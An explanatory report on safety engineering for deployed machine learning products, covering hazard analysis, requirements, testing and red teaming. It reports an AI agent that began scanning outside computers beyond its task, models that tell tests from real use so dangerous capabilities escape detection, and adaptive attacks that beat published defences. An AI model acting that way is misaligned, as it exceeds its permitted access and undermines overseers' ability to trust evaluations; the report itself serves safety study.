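# Safety in deployed machine learning products: what industry has learned, and how it differs from academic research

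## What changes when a learned model becomes part of a product

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out the rules it follows. Engineers collect examples, choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that tunes those numbers until the function's outputs fit the examples. The tuned function is called a model. Companies now build models into hospital record systems to score patients' risk of getting worse, into cars to find pedestrians in camera images, into chatbots to answer questions, and into AI agents to carry out tasks through a series of actions with tools. Whoever sells or runs such a product has to decide how safe it must be, test it, monitor it in use, repair it when it fails, and justify all of this to other people. Engineers have done this work for aircraft, cars and medical devices for decades, but they developed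 their methods for hardware and hand-written programs, and some of those methods are hard to apply to a learned model.

### Learned and written software

Software engineers ordinarily check a program against a specification, a statement of what it must do for every input it may meet. The specification for a simple brake controller might state that the brakes engage whenever the time to collision falls below some number of seconds, and an engineer can check this by reading the code. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, asked what the specification would be for recognising a pedestrian, and nobody has one. People recognise a man in a rain cape, or a child half hidden by a parked car, without being able to state the rule, and everyday categories like these seem to need examples as well as definitions. Developers turn to machine learning because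 they cannot write such a specification, so a more diligent team could not supply it either.

Perhaps the examples used to train and test a model could serve as its specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) sketched an ideal process in which the test data states the requirements and the training data is the design. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes something similar as common practice, though it yields only a partial specification. Salay and Czarnecki think data can't replace a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set covers only the cases someone happened to collect. Successful training doesn't verify the model either, because the procedure fits the model to those same cases. The model may also learn incidental details of how the data was collected, and dangerous situations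 are often as rare in the data as they are on the road. After release, conditions may change so that the data no longer matches them, which engineers call drift.

Salay and Czarnecki roughly estimated this loss by asking which checking methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for hazards from malfunctions, would still apply to a learned component. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. With a specification but a model whose inner workings people cannot read, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do, because engineers can no longer inspect the logic line by line. A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has both problems. The scores don't measure how much each method improves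 safety, but they suggest why developers rely so heavily on testing.

Learned models also fail differently from written programs. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes the distinction engineers make between random hardware failures and systematic software failures. A hardware part wears out at an unpredictable moment, while a bug causes a failure every time its trigger occurs. A trained detector's mistakes resemble bugs in this respect, since the same image will normally produce the same mistake. But no one can list the triggering images beforehand, so engineers rely on statistics, such as the share of pedestrians the detector misses in a sample of test images. (Many chatbots also add real randomness, because the software draws each word from a set of probabilities.) *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) concluded that designers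 must assume a learned component will fail from time to time. Much of the product's safety then depends on how the rest of it handles those failures.

### The same detector in a car and in a photo album

In a small worked example, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a simulator, and published the complete safety argument for its learned part in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. While a human drives the car, a radar finds objects ahead and software computes the time to collision. When that time drops below four seconds, a learned detector classifies whether the object in the camera image is a pedestrian. A separate check rejects images that do not resemble the training data. If the detector finds a pedestrian and the image passes the check, the car brakes at full power.

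The team identified two hazards. The detector may miss a pedestrian, which can easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The car may also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, such as a traffic cone, which can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The team derived error limits from these hazards. The detector may miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres.

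Neither error rate means much apart from how the car uses the detector. At ten images a second, one false detection per thousand images would mean one every 100 seconds, but the car uses the detector's output only when the radar has already found something on a collision course, which happens far less often. The 7 percent miss rate is just as hard to interpret by itself, because the car sees the same pedestrian many times during an approach. Borg and colleagues therefore added a requirement that, in 99 percent of runs of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. If misses fell independently on 7 percent of images, about 4 percent of runs would contain two or more, four times what the requirement allows. Misses are unlikely to be independent, since consecutive images look much alike and a detector that misses a pedestrian once may well miss the same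 pedestrian again.

Now suppose a company puts the same detector into a photo app, where it gathers pictures of people into an album. A 7 percent miss rate leaves some pictures out, but nobody gets hurt, and the company could reasonably ship a worse detector. Or suppose the detector stays in the car, but the car no longer has a driver. The team rated a missed pedestrian as controllable because the driver could brake. Without a driver, that rating no longer holds, even though the model is unchanged.

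Industry has made this mistake with conventional technology. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recount how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for its use in the 737 MAX. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, and pilots were not told about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives weather prediction in aviation as a reverse case, where forecasts are often wrong but flying is safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. On this view, a component can be reliable by itself, but safety is a property of the whole system, including its people.

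### What surrounds the model

Much of that system is easy to overlook. A detector typically outputs a confidence score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the product acts. A lower threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more detections of pedestrians who aren't there. Borg and colleagues found that even the formula for choosing among candidate models involved a trade-off of this kind, so the whole team needed to agree on the formula.

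Errors can also enter through the data pipeline, the software that gathers and prepares a model's inputs. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) describes a tool that helps the Atlanta fire department choose buildings to inspect. Its developers had to join twelve datasets in which the same address might be spelled differently. A wrong match would give the model false information about a building, and testing the model on clean data would not reveal the error.

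The choice of what to predict can also do harm. Kroll and colleagues cite a healthcare model that allocated extra care using each patient's past costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. Its developers missed the problem even though they had explicitly worried about bias.

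Chatbots add a further complication because the company selling the product often does not own the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who combines a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface to make a chatbot. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the supplier may update the model outside the product owner's control. Conventional certification assumes that the approved configuration stays fixed, but such an update can change it without any action by the product company. The company's own prompts, document searches and tools also shape what the model does.

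### Hazard, risk and the limits of use

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. For example, a car following another too closely is in a hazardous state, whether or not it crashes. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, a definition the EU's AI Act also uses (European Commission, *Article 3*). Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which allows for some remaining risk and means that someone has to decide how much is reasonable.

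One way to reduce risk is to limit a product to its operational design domain, the stated conditions, such as places, weather, users and tasks, in which it is meant to work. The term comes from driving, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists restrictions on environment, geography, time of day and traffic. The simulated brake is meant to work only on single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a self-driving vehicle operates safely within its limits, detects when conditions fall outside them, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a driver. Such limits are much harder to set for a chatbot, because its users can type anything and its developers cannot test every use in advance.

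An incident is an event in which a deployed system caused harm or nearly did. Official definitions are often narrower. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to it. The EU's "serious incident" requires a grave outcome, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. A robotaxi that stops just short of hitting a cyclist is therefore an incident under the first definition, an AI hazard under the OECD's and not a serious incident under the EU's, so totals from different bodies can't be compared without checking their definitions.

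### The life cycle

Work on a product generally begins with requirements. The company identifies hazards, decides how much risk it will tolerate, and turns that decision into acceptance criteria, which are conditions set in advance that the system must meet before release. The miss rate for the simulated brake is one such criterion.

Engineers next test the model on data not used to train it, then test the whole product. Under ISO 21448, a car standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, they test known dangerous scenarios, then search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the product, for example by improving the model, adding a safeguard or narrowing the operational design domain (the conditions in which the product is designed to operate).

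A careful company first releases a new version to a small share of users or vehicles, and expands the release only if the measurements remain acceptable. It keeps monitoring the system for drift and for problems that the tests missed. When an incident occurs, the company contains the damage, finds the cause and repairs it. Learned models are awkward to repair because retraining to fix one error can change behaviour elsewhere, and old test results may no longer apply. Assurance, the work of giving others justified confidence that the system is acceptably safe, draws on all these activities. It usually results in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

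Machine learning teams have tended to divide the work differently. A survey by Paleyes and colleagues, first released in 2020, reviewed published accounts of deployments, mostly from the previous five years. It sorted the difficulties into four stages: managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Practitioners reported problems at every stage, and the stages overlapped and fed back into one another. Academic research focused most on training. The survey is dated, since it predates the chatbot boom, and it did not rank the problems by severity. Its scope is still informative because it excluded the formulation of requirements.

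In a study from late 2021 and early 2022, Dobbe and Wolters (2024, *Toward Sociotechnical AI*) asked people in the financial industry to draw their own process, and found a similar one. The drawings ran from experiment through deployment to operations. They concentrated on technical measures of the model and included little about the people and institutions around it. All the cases relied on the same outside vendor, so that company's habits may have influenced the drawings. Still, both accounts describe a process for producing a working model and keeping it working, and neither starts from the question of who could get hurt.

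### Two traditions called safety

System safety engineers, who work in fields such as aviation, cars and medical devices, worry that harm will come from the way parts, people and organisations interact, even when every part meets its specification. AI safety researchers concentrate on how models themselves behave. They worry that a capable model will act against its developers' intentions, fail on unusual or hostile inputs, or help someone do serious damage, and many of them care most about catastrophes from future systems.

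Work on AI safety overlaps with work on reliability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that much technical AI safety work, such as detecting anomalous inputs, already amounts to estimating and improving the reliability of components. They would count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy that the field has often treated as marginal.

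Among critics from engineering, Kroll and colleagues accept that good scores for robustness or alignment are necessary, but deny that they establish safety. Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, arguing that no one can judge a model's safety without knowing its use. This seems right for the emergency brake, because the engineers know the car, the road and the driver, and can work back from the crash they want to prevent to the error rate they can accept.

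The argument is harder to apply to a developer that supplies one model to thousands of other companies, because the developer has no single system to analyse and some properties of the model will appear in every product built on it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A product team that analyses its own hazards carefully can still inherit that problem from its supplier.

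## Writing safety requirements for a learned component

A safety requirement states what a component must achieve for the whole product to stay within an acceptable level of risk. Engineers usually derive it from the top down. They name the harms they want to prevent, identify the hazards that could cause them, decide how often each hazard may end in harm, and divide that allowance among the parts of the product. The last step is especially hard with a learned component, because engineers have to turn a limit on harm to people into a target for a model's outputs. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) takes an example from an earlier template for arguing that a self-driving vehicle is safe. The template includes sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that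 contain them. It doesn't show how the detector's score affects the crash rate, so a reader can't tell whether 87 percent is good enough.

### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

Someone has to find the hazards before anyone can set such numbers. Suppose a company wants to fit ordinary cars with a pedestrian emergency brake like the one Borg and colleagues built in a simulator, using the same radar, learned detector, image check and braking software.

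In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), analysts work upwards from the parts. They divide the product into components, write down what each one is for, list the ways it could fail, and trace every failure to its cause and its effect. They then score how severe the effect would be, how likely the failure is, and how hard it would be to detect in time. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", which analysts use to decide what to fix first. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, scored each item from 1 to 5, so their highest possible number was 125. A few rows for the pedestrian brake might look like this, with scores invented for illustration:

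| Component | Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Reports no object | Dirt on the sensor | The software never consults the detector, and the car does not brake | 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 |
| Detector | Misses a pedestrian | The person looks unlike the training examples | The car does not brake | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 |
| Detector | Takes a traffic cone for a pedestrian | The cone resembles a person in poor light | The car brakes hard for no reason | 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 |
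| Brake actuator | Does not respond | A broken connection | The car does not brake | 5 × 1 × 2 = 10 |

On these scores the company should work on the detector first, but it should treat the numbers with care. Sulaman and colleagues gave 80 to a software defect that stops a car from switching back from automatic to manual braking, and only 15 to an attacker who impersonates a sensor. They gave both the top score for severity but thought the attack very unlikely, and they warned that the number can mislead in such cases. Their likelihood scale runs from 0.01 percent to 50 percent, a 5,000-fold difference that becomes only a factor of five in the scores.

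The learned detector also makes the column for causes less useful. An engineer who traces a failure to a bug or a broken connection can repair it. But a cause such as "the person looks unlike the training examples" covers countless people, and nobody can point to the part of the model that needs repair. The analysis still shows that missed pedestrians matter, but it does little to help the company prevent them.

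### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the accident instead. Analysts treat accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. They first list losses, here death or injury to anyone in or near the car, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the car continuing towards a pedestrian when it could still stop. As *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains, they then invert each hazard into a constraint: the car must start braking early enough to stop before it reaches a pedestrian.

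Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The braking software commands the brakes and receives information from the radar, the detector, the image check and a speed sensor. The driver can also press the brake pedal, and the company can change the software through updates. For each command, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe. The software might fail to brake for a pedestrian, brake when nobody is there, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon. Finally, they work out how each could happen.

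A car can fail to brake for a pedestrian even when each part meets its own specification. Suppose a man in a rain cape steps into the road and the detector correctly recognises him as a pedestrian. Few people in the training data wore capes, so the image check rejects the picture, the software disregards the detection, and the car hits him. A more accurate detector would not prevent this. The company needs a requirement for what the car does after the check rejects an image, such as slowing down and warning the driver.

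Or take brakes that release too soon. In the system that Sulaman and colleagues analysed, a driver who intervenes during automatic braking deactivates it for that encounter. A frightened driver who only taps the pedal might therefore end up with less braking than the car would have applied alone. The requirement that follows concerns the software and the pedal: the driver's input may add to automatic braking but not reduce it. (An engineer would also have to consider the driver who has good reason to cancel a false alarm.)

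In the pedestrian brake, the learned model supplies information to a controller that people wrote. Sometimes the model is itself the controller, as when a company trains a driving policy by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for a trained control policy.

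### How the two methods compare in practice

STPA's developers have reported that it finds hazards that older methods miss. Sulaman and colleagues tested this on a forward collision avoidance system. One analyst applied FMEA and found 21 hazards, and another applied STPA and found 22, for a combined total of 30 distinct hazards. Eight came only from FMEA. The paper reports nine that came only from STPA, but its detailed list shows eleven, because two of the broader STPA hazards each match two from FMEA. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals between components. Neither analyst found any hazard caused by human error. With only one analyst per method, the differences may reflect the people as much as the methods, but the results suggest that a single analysis will miss some hazards.

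*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) is somewhat more favourable to STPA. It found that 21 students at the University of Stuttgart identified safety requirements more effectively with STPA than with FMEA, but took longer. How much the extra time matters depends on what the company would otherwise miss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. By Google's account, finding the same defects at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The effort was small for such a benefit, though Google estimated the benefit in hindsight and for one service.

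Few people in machine learning have training in either method. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners, from six companies, who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then talked through how they would apply each one to a system they had assessed before.

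The practitioners liked the structure of both methods, since much of their existing work was brainstorming and improvised tests. FMEA seemed familiar, and several thought its ordered steps would improve the exercises they already ran. They valued that STPA starts with the people affected and what those people could lose, and they thought its diagram would help them see how a model fits into a larger decision.

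Participants' doubts about failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) began with its first step, listing a product's functions, because a large model doesn't divide neatly into parts with separate functions. They could name some failures, such as a chatbot giving worse answers to people from poorer postcodes, but weren't confident that they could name them all. They also had trouble scoring likelihood. One researcher said of future risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

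Participants asked where to draw the boundary of an STPA diagram, and an ethicist thought control loops would represent social relationships poorly. Many wanted concrete evidence that the method worked before investing in it, and one product manager described both methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The study can't provide that evidence because it records first impressions, and nobody carried out a full analysis. Only two of the 30 participants worked as engineers. Even so, unfamiliarity doesn't seem to fully explain the difficulty of dividing a model into functions, since a trained safety engineer would face it too.

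### From a target for harm to a permitted miss rate

STPA assigns no probabilities, and FMEA scores are only ranks, so the company still has to work out how often the detector may miss a pedestrian. Suppose, for illustration, a car has one hazardous encounter with a pedestrian every 10,000 miles, one missed pedestrian in ten suffers serious harm, and the company will accept one serious harm per 100 million miles.

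In 100 million miles the car has 10,000 hazardous encounters. The target allows one serious harm, and since one miss in ten leads to serious harm, it allows ten misses. Ten misses in 10,000 encounters is a permitted miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The same calculation as a formula is:

serious harms per mile = encounters per mile × misses per encounter × serious harms per miss

Only the middle term on the right describes the detector, so the requirement can change even if the model stays the same. If the company moves the cars to a city where hazardous encounters are ten times as frequent, the permitted miss rate falls to 1 in 10,000. If the company instead removes the driver in the original example, and half of all misses then cause serious harm rather than a tenth, the permitted rate falls to 1 in 5,000. The example also assigns the whole allowance to missed pedestrians. A real company would have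 to reserve some for brake failures, false alarms, cyclists and other hazards.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) gives a fuller version of this calculation for automated vehicles, using the mean time between failures (MTBF). The model combines the probability of driving in each speed range with the probability of a dangerous traffic situation at those speeds. By its figures, only 19.9 percent of severe perception errors can turn into a vehicle failure, so perception can be allowed to fail about five times as often as the vehicle. The calculation assumes that perception is equally reliable at every speed. This holds only while the sensors' range exceeds the distance at which the car must detect hazards, which grows with speed.

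### Errors that come in runs

A machine learning team still can't directly check a requirement of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, because teams usually test detectors on separate images. Multiplying per-image miss rates gives the miss rate per encounter only if misses in consecutive images are independent of one another. Suppose, again for illustration, that the car fails to brake only if the detector misses a pedestrian in three consecutive images, and that tests show a miss rate of 10 percent per image. If the misses were independent, the rate per encounter would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which would exactly meet the requirement.

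That multiplication is valid only if misses are independent, and misses of the same pedestrian in successive images usually are not. Suppose that 5 percent of pedestrians are of a kind the detector always misses, and that it misses each of the others independently in about 5.3 percent of images. The average miss rate is still 10 percent per image, but the car now fails to brake in about 5 percent of encounters, which is fifty times the permitted rate. If the car failed to brake only after ten misses in a row, the multiplication would give one failure in ten billion encounters, but the car would still fail to brake for the same 5 percent of people.

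Salay and colleagues avoid this mistake by writing requirements for sequences of errors. They pair a driving situation with the pattern of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left may fail to detect an oncoming vehicle over several images, conclude that the road is clear, and turn into its path. A pattern can be specific, such as missing objects within 20 metres in at least 30 percent of the images. Engineers then set limits on how often the situation arises, how often the pattern occurs and how often the two together end in a crash, much as in the pedestrian calculation. They must also show that their list covers all the dangerous patterns, which may be the hardest part.

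The method also separates the conditions that affect perception, which removes some of the correlation. Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 2,000 in daylight but 1 in 100 at dusk. If 5 percent of hazardous encounters happen at dusk, the overall miss rate is just under 1 in 1,000, and the product passes. If the true share is 10 percent, the overall rate is about 1.5 in 1,000, and it fails. The company therefore needs to know both how common each condition is and how the detector performs in it.

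### From operating conditions to training data

An operational design domain may take only a few lines to describe, such as "rural roads in clear daylight". A human driver can interpret that description, but a learned detector depends on examples, so engineers have to translate it into a specification of data. The safety process that Borg and colleagues followed has a separate stage for this. The team first writes data requirements that match the model's safety requirements, then produces three data sets, one each for development, internal testing and final verification.

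Data requirements are hard to write, partly because the number of conditions grows quickly. If a team chose six properties, such as distance, clothing and the angle of the sun, and divided each into five levels, it would have 15,625 combinations to cover. A seventh property would raise that to 78,125. The team also cannot be sure that it has chosen the properties that affect the model's performance. Salay and colleagues quote a published requirement that data include a "sufficient range of environmental factors" within the intended conditions, but this wording does not define what counts as sufficient.

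Simulation can produce rare combinations cheaply, but Borg and colleagues found that it particularly limited the value of their negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. A plausible reason is that simulated worlds contain only the objects their makers put there, so they lack many of the things on a real road that might resemble a person.

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners about this work in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. Two of the ten interviews were with academics who had previously worked in industry. The five companies in the study included a carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a telecommunications firm. They identified 17 challenges in six groups. These also cover runtime monitors, which are separate components that watch a model in use and warn, block or hand over control.

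| Group | Number of challenges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Missing guidelines for data selection | 4 | Teams choose data by habit and have no agreed measure of variety or completeness |
| Unclear design domain | 2 | The available data determines the intended conditions of use |
| Unsuitable safety standards | 3 | Standards prescribe a process but give no acceptable failure rates for software |
| Lack of insight into the model's decisions | 3 | A supplier keeps the details of the model secret |
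| Missing conditions for runtime checks | 2 | Engineers do not know what confidence score is high enough |
| Overhead of monitoring | 3 | A monitor needs scarce computing power and rejects some correct detections |

Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for how varied or complete their data should be. One recalled an instruction to collect images in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Someone else gave the example of a requirement that images contain a road, which leaves the kind of road unspecified.

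Perhaps the most worrying finding is that some teams apparently choose the design domain, the conditions in which the product is supposed to work, to fit the data they already have. In principle, a company chooses the domain first and then collects data to match. Starting from the data may be sensible if the company openly narrows the domain and keeps the product inside it. Otherwise, the stated conditions will be wider than the evidence supports.

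Heyn and colleagues also proposed a chain of causes, starting with suppliers protecting their intellectual property, which prevents engineers from examining the model. Without that access, engineers can't relate the model's confidence scores to its real performance, and without clear measures of performance they can't specify how varied the training data must be. One interviewee directly supported the first link, saying of the model's secrecy, "That's not our choice." The other links are less certain because the researchers inferred causes from how interviewees worded separate statements. Even with access to the model, a team still wouldn't know how much rain to include in the training data. The recommendation to replace habit with a documented process for choosing data therefore seems better supported than the hope that access to the model would solve the problem.

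### Requirements for chatbots and AI agents

The emergency brake has a fixed task, but a language model may have many uses, or none defined in advance. Participants in the study by Rismani and colleagues questioned how either FMEA or STPA would work for such a model. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), which draws on interviews with 19 practitioners, reports that teams building products on language models must often judge qualities that depend on context and are hard to define.

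*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, October 2026) draws on interviews with 36 practitioners and concludes that teams building AI agents mostly discover requirements by running the agent. A team starts with a vague need, builds a first version, observes what it does, and turns the failures into new requirements. By the end, the requirements have become criteria for evaluating the agent's behaviour. One practitioner said, "our acceptance criterion is that it at least passes the edge cases".

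Much of the specification ends up in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives the model. One practitioner called writing this prompt a requirements decision, while another saw it as a technical tweak. This matters for safety because a team that treats a new sentence in the prompt as a tweak may change what the product is supposed to do without any review. Cannavale and colleagues advise teams to keep a record of prompt versions and review them with stakeholders.

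One case from their interviews shows both the value and the danger of learning from failures. A company had built an agent to analyse logs, the records that computers keep of their activity, and had told it to act as an analyst. The agent began writing scripts to scan computers outside the company. The practitioner who described this proposed completely rewriting the system prompt. The team had discovered a requirement, but only because the agent happened to misbehave where someone noticed. A dangerous action that occurs in one run in 1,000 has about a 95 percent chance of not appearing in 50 trial runs.

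More than half of the practitioners worked on products for outside clients. The researchers relied on what participants told them and did not examine any prompts or tests. They expect the pattern to be weaker in safety-critical or heavily regulated fields, where more of the specification is written at the start. One participant on a small, well-defined project had written a simple specification at the start, and it proved largely right.

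Hazard analysis could supply some of the missing requirements earlier, even for an agent whose tasks nobody can list. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends analysing the system around the model, which doesn't require understanding the model's inner workings. For the log-analysis agent, analysts could have listed its tools and considered what would happen if it used each one at the wrong time or on the wrong target. They would probably have noticed that an agent able to run scripts could reach other people's computers. The resulting requirement would be that the agent can connect only to machines on an approved list. Engineers can build that restriction into the network and test it directly, regardless of the prompt.

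## Testing before release, and tests against misuse and attack

Once a team has written a requirement, it needs a way to test whether the product meets it. Engineers can check a network restriction on an AI agent by having the agent try to reach a forbidden machine. A limit such as "miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians" is harder to check, because no team can test the product on every pedestrian it could encounter. The team has to test a sample and judge how far the result applies on the road.

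### What each kind of test can show

Most teams start by measuring held-out accuracy, the share of correct outputs on data they kept out of training. Suppose the detector in the emergency brake misses 60 of 1,000 pedestrians. The measured miss rate is 6 percent, but the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could exceed 7 percent. If the detector missed 300 of 5,000 different pedestrians, the margin would shrink to about 0.7 points, keeping the range below 7 percent, and the detector would pass. Either result holds only for pedestrians and conditions like those in the sample.

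A model with high average accuracy can also work badly for one group. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) mentions models for telling harmless moles from cancerous ones that did well in development but were inaccurate on dark skin. Suppose 95 percent of the test patients have light skin, and the model is right about 95 percent of them but only 60 percent of the patients with dark skin. Its overall accuracy is still 93 percent. Measuring accuracy by subgroup would reveal the gap, provided the team recorded skin colour and tested enough people in each group. In a test set of 1,000, only 50 patients would have dark skin, and the 60 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

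Balayn and colleagues studied how practitioners decide that an image model is ready. They gave 18 practitioners, all with at least three years in industry or public organisations, an imaginary model that identifies the type of room in a photograph, meant for a system to help blind people. Its developer had trained it on polished pictures from the web, but its users would photograph their own homes. Most participants concentrated on accuracy and on which rooms the model confused. Only two worried about changes such as darker photographs, although the brief contained strong hints about the mismatch. Three quarters of the more experienced participants discussed looking for hidden failures only after the interviewer prompted them.

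They also disagreed about how good the model had to be. One wanted more than 95 percent accuracy because the users were blind. Others would have compared the model with existing models or with how often people agree, and some would have left the decision to the business. Nobody had a precise way to weigh one kind of failure against another. People may be less careful with a hypothetical model than with their own, but the lack of a threshold is consistent with what Heyn and colleagues heard about missing data requirements.

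In a scenario test, the team checks how the product behaves in important situations, however rare. A carmaker might test how its car responds to a pedestrian in a rain cape, and a chatbot company might test how its chatbot responds to a user who mentions suicide. A pass shows that the product behaved acceptably in that situation, but not how often the situation arises. Simulation lets a team repeat a scenario thousands of times with different speeds, distances and light. It also tests the whole product, so if the car detects a pedestrian too late to stop, the simulation shows a collision. The results are only as accurate as the simulation of the camera, brakes and people.

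Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Random sampling instead estimates how often the system fails. If a team checks 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no failure, it can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. With a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. The rate matters much less when someone wants the failure, because a person who finds one wording that works can reuse it and post it online. A red team searches for such wordings, but a team that finds none may not have been good enough. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found the term "red teaming" so loosely defined that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

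### What OpenAI expected and what it found

A team can only test for the misuse it thinks of. In June 2020, OpenAI began letting outside developers build products on its language model GPT-3. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learned over nearly two years of doing this. OpenAI had mainly prepared for malicious code and influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It then stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. These included sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies, both of which had been less prominent in the company's first risk assessment.

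OpenAI limited how much text the model could produce at once because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study with longer outputs then showed that the limit had little effect on policy violations. The company came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content could be the greater risk.

The account gives no counts for each kind of misuse, and OpenAI could count only what it detected. Competent influence operations try to avoid notice, so the account can't show that they were rare. It does show that a well-informed company's list of likely misuses was incomplete, since a few examples are enough to establish that.

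OpenAI also tried academic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, but found that they often didn't match the risks it saw. This was partly because researchers seldom build benchmarks to guide product decisions. OpenAI listed seven faults. Some of the explanations below are this report's own illustrations.

| Fault | Why it matters to a product team |
|---|---|
| Too narrow | A test of gender bias about occupations leaves out other biases and harms |
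| Too broad | A single score for "toxicity" doesn't show whether the problem is threats, slurs or something else |
| No context of use | A sentence may be harmless in a novel and dangerous as advice to a patient |
| No free writing | A model that picks the safe answer from a list may still write an unsafe one |
| Unrealistic prompts | Real users phrase their requests differently |
| Missing safety behaviour | The product may rely on the model obeying a rule such as "never recommend a dose" |
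| Missing types of output | Erotic content went along with misuse, but the benchmarks did not cover it |

A company can avoid the first two faults, even though they seem to call for opposite remedies, by using many narrow tests chosen for its own product. OpenAI built its own measures of toxicity and classifiers for content that broke its rules.

### How tests of language models have changed

Tests now commonly let the model write freely, which makes the answers harder to grade. Early graders searched for fixed phrases. Many tests now use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems that can arise. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful. A company may also protect its chatbot with a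 filter that resembles the judge, and the chatbot then gets a nearly perfect score because the filter and the judge miss the same cases.

For AI agents, some researchers build mock workplaces with email and other tools, where a program can check whether the agent sent a forbidden message. These tests restore much of the missing context and don't require a judge, but adding tasks takes a lot of work. Tests drawn from a product's own incidents already have realistic prompts.

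Testing against fixed lists of attacks remains a weak point. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally let through almost no attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. A good score against last year's attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows what it is. Bengio and colleagues also reported models that can tell a test from real use, which is a separate reason to doubt test results.

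### Microsoft's red team

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest company account of red teaming. It describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team starts with the harm that could result from what a product can do and where people use it, then works back to the ways someone might cause that harm. A language model that summarises patient records therefore gets different tests from the same model in a creative writing tool. The approach resembles System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which also starts from losses.

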